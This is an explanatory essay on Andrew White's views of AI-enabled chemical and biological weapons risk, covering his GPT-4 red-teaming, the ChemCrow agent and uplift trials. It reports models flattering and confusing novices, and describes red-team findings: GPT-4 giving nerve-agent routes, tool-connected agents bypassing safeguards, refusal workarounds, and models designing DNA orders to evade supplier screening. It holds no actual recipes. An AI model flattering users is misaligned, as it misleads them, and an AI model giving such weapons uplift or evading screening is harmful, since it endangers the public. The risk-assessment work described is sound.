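# Andrew White's views on chemical and biological dual-use risk from AI

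## Who Andrew White is and what he found when he tested GPT-4

Andrew White is a chemical engineer who builds AI systems for scientific research. He trained in molecular simulation, the computer modelling of how molecules move, during his doctorate at the University of Washington, and later ran a group at the University of Rochester that modelled peptides. He took up machine learning during a sabbatical in Los Angeles in 2019 and then wrote a textbook, *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials*. When OpenAI released Codex, an early model for writing computer code, White and Glen Hocky of New York University tried it on chemistry software and published a short article on how such models might change their field. In 2023 he and Sam Rodriques founded FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that aims to build an "AI scientist". FutureHouse spun out a commercial company, Edison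 Scientific, in 2025. White became its chief technology officer and resigned his tenured post at Rochester.

Alongside this work, White has spent several years working on whether AI makes chemical and biological weapons easier to get. Chemistry is dual-use, meaning that its knowledge and tools can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. For example, software that helps a chemist find a better drug can also help someone look for a poison. Specialists group the gravest of these dangers as CBRN, short for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or hazards, which appears as "seaborne" in the machine transcripts of White's interviews. A language model by itself only produces text. A science agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools such as literature search, chemistry software or laboratory equipment to carry out a research task. White's opinion of GPT-4 changed sharply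 when he went from testing the model alone to testing an agent.

### Three changes of mind

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and that month began recruiting outsiders for red teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model do harmful things so that its makers can fix the faults. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company engaged more than 50 experts, in fields from education to nuclear risk, and let them use early versions of the model, including one with minimal safeguards. In late 2024, on The Cognitive Revolution's *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, White said that OpenAI staff who worried about CBRN risks had looked for people who worked on both language models and chemistry, and that he and Hocky were on "a very short list".

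There was no established method for testing GPT-4, and White remembers trying things at random. One of the first was to ask the model how to make nerve gas. It gave orderly steps with plausible reasons, and the answer looked convincing to a professional chemist. White was "a little bit spooked", and for about a month he thought the model would change how companies decide what to release.

Then he checked the chemistry by drawing the structures in the model's answers and tracing the atoms from one step to the next. Every atom in the product of a real reaction comes from the reactants, so this is a quick way to catch an invented reaction. The model's routes failed the check. "It actually had no conception of how to move atoms between molecules," he told The Cognitive Revolution. Through October and into November he regarded GPT-4 as only a nice incremental improvement. He has since noticed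 that models of this kind learn to explain the rules of a reaction or the properties of a molecule quite well before they learn to count electrons correctly, the reverse of the order one would expect from a machine.

The other testers found similar faults. OpenAI reported in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that longer answers were more likely to contain errors and that requests for multi-step instructions tended to produce vague or inaccurate answers. It also reported that the inaccurate answers often appeared persuasive, so a would-be poisoner without White's training could not easily have recognized the errors.

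The third phase began in late November, when White started connecting the model to other software. Two recent papers, ReAct and MRKL, had shown how to make a language model alternate between reasoning in text and calling an outside program. This fixed the weakness he had found, because a model that only passes a molecule to a chemistry program and reads the result doesn't have to keep track of the atoms itself. With the model "on these rails", he made rapid progress, and by the end of December he again thought that this was "maybe a big deal". He also found that the safeguards OpenAI was then developing had no effect once he had attached tools.

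White was recalling events from two years earlier and hesitated over some of the dates, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* supports the outline of his account. It describes a red teamer, whom OpenAI does not name, who gave GPT-4 several tools, including a literature search, a molecular structure lookup and a check of commercial catalogues, and asked it to find and buy a compound similar to a leukaemia drug. The tester ordered one of the compounds it suggested. The supplier asked for an institutional address and the compound arrived, but OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier's check had worked as intended. The report adds that someone could repeat the exercise starting from a dangerous compound. The tester was most likely White, since the description closely matches his work, but this is an inference.

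### "Right now, that exists"

White's findings became public a month after GPT-4's release, when the Financial Times published *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023) on 14 April. The article opened by reporting that White had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. He told the newspaper that he had fed the model scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers through plug-ins, and that it had even found a place to make the compound. He expected the technology to "equip everyone with a tool to do chemistry faster and more accurately", but he also saw a significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry with it, a risk he said exists "right now".

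Murgia reports only that GPT-4 suggested a compound. The article mentions no synthesis or toxicity test, so the evidence that the compound would have been harmful is White's judgement as a chemist. His result is also in some tension with OpenAI's own summary. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* states that the model readily re-engineered some harmful compounds already described online, but that red teamers "could not successfully compel the model to engineer new biochemical substances". That statement may cover only the model without tools, or OpenAI may not have counted a suggested structure as engineering. The report does not make clear whether either explanation is correct.

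Other testers were less worried than White. Lauren Kahn, a security researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, spent about ten hours with the model, mostly the version without safety training, and told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, "I didn't think it was that scary." She made an exception for connecting the model to other systems, as White had done. OpenAI thought the main danger was speed. Its testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to search engines, and in some cases the model saved several hours without loss of accuracy. This was an early attempt to measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet, but Gaulkin notes that nobody rigorously compared GPT-4's speed with that of other methods.

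OpenAI used the red team's findings to retrain the model. Its contractors rewarded refusals of certain kinds of request, and a second copy of GPT-4 scored answers against written rules for use in training. The company also trained classifiers, programs that flag suspect text, to help monitor use after release. Murgia wrote that White's findings allowed OpenAI to "ensure such results would not appear" in the public version. OpenAI claimed less in the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, writing that it had reduced the risk in many areas and that "many risks still remain". It told the Financial Times that it had tested plug-ins before launch, but its published example of tool-assisted chemistry shows only the early model. White also tested later models for OpenAI, including o1 in 2024.

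### ChemCrow

ChemCrow, one of the first science agents in chemistry, grew out of the December experiments. White built it with Philippe Schwaller's laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne and researchers at IBM. The team posted a first description, *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023), on 11 April 2023, three days before the Financial Times article. A much revised version appeared in a journal under the same title a year later (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2024).

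A program gives GPT-4 the user's request, a list of tools with descriptions, and a fixed format for its replies. The model first writes a "thought" about where the task stands and what to do next, then names a tool and writes its input. The program stops the model's output, runs the tool, and adds the result to the text as an "observation". The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer.

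The first version of ChemCrow had 13 tools and the published one 18. Some are general, such as web search and a program that answers questions from scientific papers. Others convert a chemical's name into the text notation used by chemistry software, look up its price, predict and plan reactions, or run safety checks. In the published version, one tool also sends instructions to RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory, which users operate over the internet. When asked to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent, ChemCrow found a suitable molecule, planned the reaction and had the robot make it. It did the same for three known catalysts. When the platform rejected a procedure, for example because it called for too little solvent, ChemCrow read the error and revised the instructions until they passed, which a person would normally have to do.

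All four products were harmless and already known. In a separate exercise, ChemCrow helped the team find a new light-absorbing molecule. It trained a small statistical model on existing data and proposed a compound to absorb light at 369 nanometres. When made, the compound absorbed at 336 nanometres.

Bran and colleagues acknowledge that someone with access to the same tools could have used them one at a time, "with likely the same result". ChemCrow chose the tools and passed results between them for the user. This matters for dual use because it lowers the barrier for people who are not experts, which Bran and colleagues present as a benefit.

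For the first version of the paper, the authors did the human scoring themselves, comparing ChemCrow with GPT-4 alone on 12 tasks. They rated ChemCrow nearly 4.4 points higher out of ten for its chemistry and 2.75 points higher for task completion, but conceded that an impartial team should repeat the comparison. For the published version, four evaluators from a panel of expert chemists judged 14 tasks on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and task completion. They strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder problems. GPT-4 alone did better only on easy tasks, such as the synthesis of paracetamol, where it could reproduce an answer from its training data. The two systems scored about the same on reasoning, as one would expect when the same model does the reasoning in both.

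The team also had another copy of GPT-4 grade the answers. It gave higher scores to answers from the version without tools because they were fluent and seemed complete, and it missed the invented chemistry in them. White had made much the same mistake in his first month of testing.

These results show that tools make a language model much more reliable at chemistry. They provide little evidence about uplift, because the model ChemCrow beat had no internet access or other aids. The team did not compare ChemCrow with a person using a search engine and the same free software, which would be more relevant to misuse.

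Bran and colleagues softened their view of the danger between the two versions. In April 2023 they gave dual use its own section, with an example involving nerve agents, and warned that a user could turn the system to malicious ends "with relative ease". A year later they judged that ChemCrow carried risks similar to those of the separate open-source tools, so extensive mitigation was "not currently essential". The later system had more tools and a robot attached to it. Its safety checks may account for some of the change in tone, but much of it seems to reflect a changed judgement about what such a tool adds.

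### The reaction in Washington

The main source for what happened next is White's own account in *Automating Science*, a January 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast. He said the ChemCrow preprint "set off this crazy storm" among people already anxious about the pace of AI. By his account, Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, presented it to the president in a half-hour slot, around the time the White House was receiving Sam Altman of OpenAI and other technology executives. White believed that no other research paper had ever had its own place on the president's schedule. He was clearly speaking from memory, as he could not recall Sullivan's surname, which comes from the episode notes.

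White went to the White House himself and met "a lot of three letter agencies I didn't really want to meet". One asked how the work affected explosives, and another asked how it affected nuclear breakout time, the time a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. White told them he was not really sure. His expertise was in simulating molecules, and ChemCrow had made insect repellent. He thought the agencies had come to him because so few people at the time knew both AI and science. When asked on Latent Space whether the models of 2023 had made it easier to cause such harm, he said "basically no".

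## Whether knowledge or material is the main barrier to such weapons

White's "basically no" depends on his view that material is usually a greater obstacle than knowledge to making such weapons. He told Latent Space that when he started testing GPT-4, the big open question was how much of the work was "intellectually bottlenecked". A language model might remove the bottleneck for someone who lacks only knowledge, but a clear explanation won't supply the physical material to someone who cannot obtain, make or handle it.

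White thinks most of the dangerous information is already public. He said that Wikipedia describes how chemists make many dangerous compounds, and that there is little mystery about what most biological weapons attack in the human body. He argues that much of the remaining work is "pushing material around". His example was nuclear weapons, which take a lot of centrifuges running at very high speed. The steps are not much of a secret, and a language model might help someone organise the plant a little better, but they would still have to build it, so on this view a model that supplies information adds little.

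White's argument has a gap, because handling material also takes knowledge. Nuclear weapons support it best, since they need an industrial plant. He said that the CBRN categories are all "a little different", and when the hosts asked whether people should spend more time on the problem, he replied that his opinion was "not formed fully".

### "Basically no" and the warnings of 2023

White sounded more worried in April 2023, when he told the Financial Times that there was already a risk of people using GPT-4 to do dangerous chemistry. That same month, Campbell, Herington and White (2023) wrote in *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* that several recent examples had shown GPT-4 could help synthesize dangerous compounds.

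The statements are partly about different things. In 2023 White described what a professional chemist could get GPT-4 to do when it was connected to tools. In 2026 he asked whether language models had made things easier for people who wanted to cause harm. An expert's demonstration is weak evidence on that question, because the expert could probably have managed without the model.

Still, White seems to have changed his mind. He said of the early worries that "we thought this could unlock a lot of stuff", but that he did not think this had happened. He added that he had not seen much evidence of models speeding up such work in practice. His not having seen much is weak evidence, because attacks of this kind are so rare. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), a report for the research institute RAND, found only 36 biological attacks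 among the 209,706 terrorist attacks that one database records over 50 years. That is less than one a year, so even a doubling would be hard to notice in the three years after GPT-4's release.

### The chain from intent to harm

In their 2023 paper, Campbell and colleagues analyze bottlenecks more carefully, using a chain of steps adapted from earlier work on biological risk. Someone who intends harm must choose a method, then design, manufacture, test and deploy the weapon. Each step is a barrier that takes some expertise or resources to overcome. If analysts can estimate how likely different people are to overcome each barrier, they can also estimate how much a given policy would help.

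The paper distinguishes three levels of resources:

- Low-resource actors are ordinary people who know little about machine learning or chemical synthesis and can buy only what consumer shops sell.
- Moderate-resource actors are committed and fairly knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some access to laboratory equipment or powerful computers. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995.
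- High-resource actors are states or organisations of similar capacity, which can recruit specialists, buy on an industrial scale and keep a programme going for years.

Campbell and colleagues' remedy adds noise to published chemical data. It is meant to hinder actors with low to moderate resources at the design step. A state could probably rebuild the data.

A simplified three-step version of the chain shows what is right in White's argument. The chance of harm is the chance of a workable design, times the chance of producing the weapon given that design, times the chance of deploying it once produced. The numbers below are invented.

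| Case | Design | Production | Deployment | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Perfect help with design | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.004 |
| Some help with production | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.010 |

Perfect help with design only doubles the risk, while raising the chance of production from 2 to 10 percent multiplies it by five. If a step has a chance *p* of success, help with that step can multiply the total risk by at most 1/*p*. The limit here is 2 for design, 5 for deployment and 50 for production. If the information needed for a design is already public, the chance of success at that step is fairly high, and a language model cannot raise it much.

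But a language model may also help with production. If production usually fails because people make mistakes they don't understand, a model that explains those mistakes could raise the 0.02 to 0.10 without supplying any material. White's conclusion depends on why production is hard, which the chain does not establish.

The cult Aum Shinrikyo made sarin, but according to Mouton and colleagues its attempt to make a biological weapon failed because its members did not understand the bacterium. Lack of knowledge seems to have been a serious barrier, at least in the biological programme.

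The calculation also leaves out how many people try. Fifty groups with a 0.002 chance of success each pose the same expected risk as ten groups with a 0.01 chance each. A language model might encourage more people to start by making the project look easy, even if its answers are wrong. The calculation also ignores repeated attempts. A group that can try production ten times, with an independent 2 percent chance each time, has about an 18 percent chance of succeeding at least once. So a model that only saves time could still raise the risk if it lets people make more attempts.

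The material bottleneck protects mainly against weak actors, so White's argument offers little reassurance about a well-equipped laboratory that lacks only a good design. If a state had a 0.9 chance of succeeding at each of production and deployment, perfect design help would raise its overall chance of success from about 0.4 to 0.8. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the response to AI-related biological risk has focused on the wrong threat actors.

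### Public information can be hard to find

OpenAI partly agreed with White when it released GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report that came with the model, information is only one of several "ingredients" that a weapons programme needs. Equipment and materials are often hard to get because of export controls and licensing, so access to GPT-4 alone is not enough.

However, OpenAI also thought that public information could be dangerous. One key risk it identified was GPT-4's ability to produce "publicly accessible but difficult-to-find information" and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. It expected this to be most useful to individuals and groups without formal scientific training. White said that most of what people need is available "if you look hard enough", but many people would not know where to look or which sources to trust.

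Some of the information also concerns how to get materials and equipment. OpenAI's testers found that GPT-4 could criticise a user's plan for acquiring what they needed and gave useful information about equipment, premises and companies. White accepts that language models speed up such logistics. However, the system card describes many of the answers as too vague to use, impractical or wrong, and OpenAI did not ask its testers to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model.

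Outside experts also disagreed about how much this mattered. John Burden of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge told Gaulkin, "I don't know if the doing-the-research bit is the biggest roadblock", though he worried that the model could cut research time. Yong-Bee Lim of the Council on Strategic Risks said that GPT-4 did not seem to provide the scientific steps that come after acquiring the material.

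### The first trials

Two trials published in early 2024 measured what language models added beyond internet access. The models are long out of date, but the trials are useful for checking White's verdict on 2023 because the models date from that year.

Mouton and colleagues formed 12 teams of three researchers to play attackers in four scenarios, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company. For each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a language model. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person, to write a plan for a biological attack. Four biologists and four security specialists scored the plans from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The final score was the geometric mean of the two ratings (the square root of their product), which penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other.

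Teams with a language model averaged 3.30 and teams without one averaged 3.52. The difference could easily be due to chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about 64 percent of the time if the models had no effect. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The trial was small, with four internet-only teams, and the published figures imply a margin of error of roughly one point either way, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. One of the two models also refused many questions, so its users went back to searching the web.

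Mouton and colleagues found that the people in a team mattered more than whether it had a model. Two extra teams with little experience of biology or language models came last and third from last out of 15, despite having a model. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around refusals, scored highest at 5.24. But Mouton and colleagues attributed its biological score to careful reading of the scientific literature, which every team could have read. (Fewer judges scored this team, and it skipped a review that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.) So the information was public, as White says, but not everyone could use it, even with the help of a 2023 model.

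OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people at student level. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists with GPT-4 used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone completed five written tasks covering the steps from choosing an agent to releasing it.

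GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten for the experts and 0.25 for the students. Neither gain was statistically significant, although Walsh (2024) notes in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that OpenAI's results would have been significant without the statistical correction OpenAI applied. On two tasks, about producing an agent in quantity and preparing it for use, GPT-4 brought the students up to the experts' baseline. The simplest version of White's argument treats these production problems as a matter of material, though the participants solved them only on paper.

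Other results support White. OpenAI found from the participants' search histories that detailed protocols, even for quite dangerous agents, were easier to find than it had expected. It also found no time savings, whereas the red team had reported saving several hours on some questions. However, the tasks took only 20 to 30 minutes each, which left little time to save. The participants also used GPT-4 without tools, and tools had been decisive in White's own tests.

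Together, the trials make "basically no" a reasonable answer to whether the chatbots of 2023 added anything to biological planning. They don't rule out a modest effect, and they didn't cover chemical weapons, White's area of expertise.

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed these and other early studies and came to much the same view as White. They argue that information is usually needed only early in the chain, and that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, and they call for research on the whole chain. They knew of no study that had tested how getting information from a language model affects the later steps. This gap is a good reason to doubt confident claims of either danger or safety.

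Opinion has since moved in the other direction. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, argues that models can already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that newer models clearly helped participants in trials that tested planning, and presents this as updating RAND's earlier result.

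### Laboratory work in chemistry and biology

White's emphasis on material fits his experience of ordinary research. He told The Cognitive Revolution that biology is complicated at every level, so even an extremely intelligent model could not find a cure for cancer just by thinking about it, and someone has to measure things. On Latent Space, he said that the people who are best at predicting experimental results in biology do about as well as those in the top quarter. Something "silly" often holds up an experiment, such as how long the reagents will take to arrive.

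FutureHouse had this problem with Robin, a science agent that looked for treatments for a common cause of blindness. Eye specialists broadly agreed on the ten best hypotheses, but beyond that their opinions were close to random. The hypothesis that succeeded after four weeks of laboratory experiments was not the one people had rated best.

White was talking about legitimate science, so applying his argument to weapons is an inference. An attacker would also have to test things and deal with failures, which supports his argument. But copying a known weapon is not the same as making a discovery, so an attacker might need far fewer experiments than a scientist.

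Robots could weaken the material bottleneck by doing the work for people who lack the skill. In late 2024 White was "pretty bearish on laboratory robotics". He said that many companies had tried to automate the physical world and "just died because of it". He added that even successful automated laboratories leave some awkward steps to people, because it isn't worth building a machine for a task that takes a person two minutes.

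*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden that proposes hypotheses about brewer's yeast, designs experiments and interprets the results with minimal human intervention. This is an advance on what White had seen, but it involves a specialised laboratory and one of the best-understood organisms in biology. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) still describes biomedical tests as "slow, costly, and partially informative", in contrast to mathematics, where a computer can check an answer almost for free.

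White has also come to think that science agents may not need robots. He said on Latent Space that FutureHouse had expected to build automated laboratories, but that an agent can instead email a contract laboratory or tell a person what to do. An attacker might in principle do the same, though staff at an outside laboratory might notice something wrong.

His comparison of chemistry with biology is harder to fit with his general argument. When The Cognitive Revolution asked why FutureHouse had chosen biology, he said that its standard methods work for many different problems. A researcher can order the gene for a small protein for about $25, and there is rarely much doubt that the protein can be made. In chemistry each molecule is "very bespoke" and may be hard to make at scale. White did not draw any conclusion about weapons from this. But if the same difference applies to weapons, material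 is a weaker barrier to biological weapons than to chemical ones, and his argument is less convincing for them.

Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting materials used to be a "passive" defence against biological weapons, and that cheaper DNA synthesis, standard reagent kits and easily available equipment have weakened it. It adds that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, so a biological attack could do much more damage than an attack whose effects stay local. Anthropic does not estimate how much the barriers have weakened, and someone who can buy a gene is still far from having a working weapon. Mouton and colleagues cite an estimate that a university laboratory could recreate a virus similar to smallpox for as little as $100,000, but such a laboratory already has trained staff and equipment.

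If Anthropic is right, information also becomes more valuable to an attacker. In the invented example, perfect help with design raises the chance of harm by 0.2 percentage points when production has a 2 percent chance of success, and by 1 percentage point when production has a 10 percent chance. White's argument therefore gets weaker as laboratory work gets easier, even if language models do not improve.

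## Where White thinks AI could add real risk

White makes several exceptions to his view that language models have added little risk. On Latent Space, he named unwritten laboratory know-how, live help with experiments, computational work and everyday logistics. He spent only a few sentences on each, so most of the evidence here comes from other people's studies.

### Know-how that nobody writes down

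Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and seldom write down. White said that after the first worries about GPT-4, concern shifted to whether models could reveal tacit knowledge about laboratory protocols, such as a technique needed only when making a substance in larger amounts. He called this "actually an area where there is some risk", an exception to his "basically no".

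White worried less about commercial models because several groups other than his own had tested them well and developers now filter dangerous answers. But developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can run or alter the model without those filters. White said only this about these models: there was "still, I think, some discussion there". This leaves a large gap in his reassurance, because if a closed model needs a filter to keep it from giving out dangerous knowledge, an equally capable open-weight model has the same knowledge and no dependable filter.

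Anthropic separates two things that people call tacit knowledge. The first is skill that is hard to put into words, such as recognising the visual cue that a reaction is ready. The second is received wisdom, the parts of a procedure that written protocols leave out. A model trained on text could plausibly piece together the second from scattered sources, but teaching the first would be much harder. *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, from SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, argues that expert tacit knowledge matters less than many people think.

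Brent and McKelvey challenged the tacit-knowledge argument in their RAND paper of December 2025. They studied a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and identified the parts of such a project that a language model can describe in words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about a virology task that is also relevant to dangerous viruses. All three gave accurate guidance, and one, Llama 3.1 405B, is open-weight.

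This weakens the argument that tacit knowledge is a barrier, and it strengthens White's concern about open-weight models. However, a novice who gets accurate guidance in a conversation may still fail in the laboratory. The bomb-maker is also an awkward example for an argument about AI, because he worked in 2011 without a language model.

### The o1 tests

White gained more direct experience of how well models plan by testing OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He described the work to The Cognitive Revolution in late 2024. Standard benchmarks existed by then, so he spent his time on more exploratory tests. He tried "some pretty wild ideas", which he did not describe, and the model came very close to completing them before getting stuck on "basically 1 step in the process".

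One bad step can ruin a long plan, so small gains in reliability matter a lot. A model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of producing a ten-step plan without errors. At 99 percent per step, the chance rises to about 90 percent. White thought that taking the most common answer from 32 runs of o1 might get it past its mistakes, but he had no chance to try this. This method removes random mistakes, but it does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time.

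White judged that o1 was "still not there" in chemistry but "very close" in biology, where it could nearly plan routine procedures such as cloning. He expected the next release to manage both chemical synthesis plans and laboratory protocols.

He also said that OpenAI's report showed o1 to be "basically above human level" on ProtocolQA. This test is part of LAB-Bench, a benchmark of more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on practical biology research that White and his colleagues at FutureHouse published in 2024. To write ProtocolQA, they introduced errors into published laboratory protocols and asked what change would fix the resulting problem.

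OpenAI's later figures make that remark doubtful. Its safety reports use a harder version of ProtocolQA that asks for short written answers. GPT-5.3 Codex, a model from early 2026, scored about 44 percent on this version, against 54 percent for human experts. It is unlikely that o1 beat the experts on it when a model more than a year newer scored below them. White may have had the multiple-choice version in mind, where a model can reach the right answer by ruling out the others. Either way, the score is weak evidence that o1 could plan laboratory work as well as a biologist. FutureHouse has since produced a successor, LABBench2, and White's talk *Training reasoning models and agents for drug discovery* lists 1,912 questions in it, some on understanding protocols.

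### Help during an experiment

By January 2026 White thought the "next frontier" was whether models could help with protocols in real time, including "troubleshooting more in the loop". A search engine can find a procedure but can't look at a failed result and suggest what went wrong. White said that in ordinary research, a person carrying out an experiment for a science agent could film it and show the model the video. A model that watches the work might give a novice with bad intentions some of the feedback a supervisor would give.

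SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from spring 2025, measures troubleshooting on paper. Its 322 questions cover practical problems in virology, and many include images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22 percent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3, which came out about four months after the full version of o1, scored 44 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts. White's forecast about the next release therefore looks fairly accurate for biology, though the test does not require a complete plan or cover chemistry.

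Jasper Götting, a researcher at SecureBio, suggests in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people call this knowledge tacit because they cannot hold so many separate facts in their heads without years of experience to connect them. He thinks a language model can hold them without that experience.

Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had Claude Opus 4, a model released in May 2025, with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. According to Anthropic's safety report on the model, people with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent, compared with 25 percent for people with only the internet. The Opus 4 group also made far fewer mistakes that would have ruined the plan. This is strong evidence that White's verdict on the models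 of 2023 does not hold for those of 2025, at least for written planning.

Results from real laboratories support his view much more strongly. In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and current language models. They attempted five tasks that together resemble the laboratory work involved in producing a virus. The three core tasks were completed by 5.2 percent of those with a model and 6.6 percent of those without one, or about four people and five people respectively. Transformer reports that participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

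So few people finished that the trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion rates. The group with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers estimated that a model multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling.

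Anthropic had run a much smaller laboratory trial in 2024, with eight people and basic biology protocols, and also found no sign that Claude helped. But everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet, and Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be a weaker barrier than many believe. Both results could be right if novices can manage simple procedures from online instructions but still fail at a long sequence of harder ones.

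A model can outscore virologists and still be of little use to a beginner because the questions in the virology test describe the problem clearly. In a laboratory, the beginner has to notice that something is wrong, describe it accurately, and have the manual skill to follow the advice. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked experts to test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up experts but confused novices by flattering them, leaving out details and showing poor strategic judgement.

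This and White's experience with o1 suggest that trained people are the ones to worry about. A plan with one wrong step is useless to someone who can't find the mistake, but a chemist might fix it in an afternoon. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. The laboratory trials by Active Site and Anthropic did not test experts, so they provide little evidence about this group.

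The evidence also comes from older models. The Active Site trial used systems from mid-2025, more than a year behind the best available in December 2026, and Brent and McKelvey used systems from 2024. Newer models may be better at asking questions that reveal what a beginner has done wrong. But Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, reviews how far benchmark scores fall short of estimating real danger, and the contrast between the virology test and the Active Site trial is a good reason not to infer laboratory success from higher scores.

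### Ordering and customer checks

White thinks that AI safety researchers overlook some simple forms of help, which he called "dumb dual use things". On Latent Space, he gave the example of a company that sells centrifuges and uses "know your customer" checks to establish who its buyers are. A language model might help someone get through the checks faster, or work out where to order something, what it should cost and what to buy first. He compared this to email, which also makes it easier to order centrifuges and is therefore dual-use "to some extent".

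The comparison with email may understate the problem, because a language model can help write the buyer's messages as well as send them. If the main obstacle to a weapon is getting hold of material, as White argues, then this is among the most useful help a model could give.

There is little evidence on how much difference this makes. Götting told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than laboratory work, which is what most evaluations test. One exception is a SecureBio test that Anthropic used on Claude Opus 4.6, which measures whether a model can design DNA orders that get past some suppliers' screening. The models could produce designs that worked or designs that escaped screening, but none could reliably do both. US law did not require screening when Transformer published its article in February 2026. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University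 pointed out that a bad actor might therefore have nothing to evade, in which case a model's skill at evasion would add little.

*how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a box of test tubes into the White House in spring 2023, around the time officials there were discussing ChemCrow. The tubes held ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande was able to get the materials, but he was an expert, and the ingredients had not yet been assembled.

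### Computational work and the "second wave"

White was most concerned about "the computational side of things", where he said some scenarios now becoming clearer could be "more dangerous or more intellectually bottlenecked". His usual argument applies less here, because design work on a computer requires no dangerous material.

White thinks the early worries about language models did not come true, but he said a "second wave" was now emerging. It includes scenarios that were "just too far fetched to consider two years ago" and that he now considers realistic. He said some smart people were paying attention to them, but he did not think the problem was solved. He never specified the scenarios and admitted that his description was "very vague". Nobody can test such a claim directly, but one can ask whether AI has recently gained abilities of this general kind.

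White's public talks since then do not fill in the details, and his slides for two talks in April 2026 do not discuss weapons. In *How to build agents for scientific discovery in 2026* (White, 2026), he described a newer type of agent as a colleague that works independently, but also noted "a huge gulf between demo and production". In *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale* (White, 2026), he wrote that "intellectual bottlenecks are growing" in science, as papers and data pile up faster than people can use them. That claim is compatible with his view that weapons depend mainly on material, as long as the weapon is a known one. Designing a new weapon is a research problem, and his own reasoning implies that AI could help much more with that.

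Biologists already have specialised AI tools that predict a protein's shape, propose new proteins or estimate the effect of a mutation. Until recently, these tools were hard to use without training. The reporter for Transformer, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's structure predictor, and struggled to understand the results. Language models are removing this difficulty. Bryce Cai said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that his team's tests had found that models make tools like AlphaFold easier to use.

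White has helped build systems that do this. He told Latent Space that a version of Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research agent, includes protein design software. His slides in *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale* describe an agent that has five protein design models and accepts a request as short as "design 92 binders for PD-L1", a protein that some cancer drugs target. The purpose is medical, but the user no longer needs to know how to run each tool.

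The most striking result so far is the creation of working viruses from AI-generated genomes. Kovac's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* (August 2026) describes how researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two models trained on the genomes of more than two million bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The models generated nearly 300 complete genomes, using one well-known bacteriophage as a template. Sixteen of them, about 5 percent, produced working viruses that killed the bacterium *E. coli*, including strains that had become resistant to the original virus. The researchers hope to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

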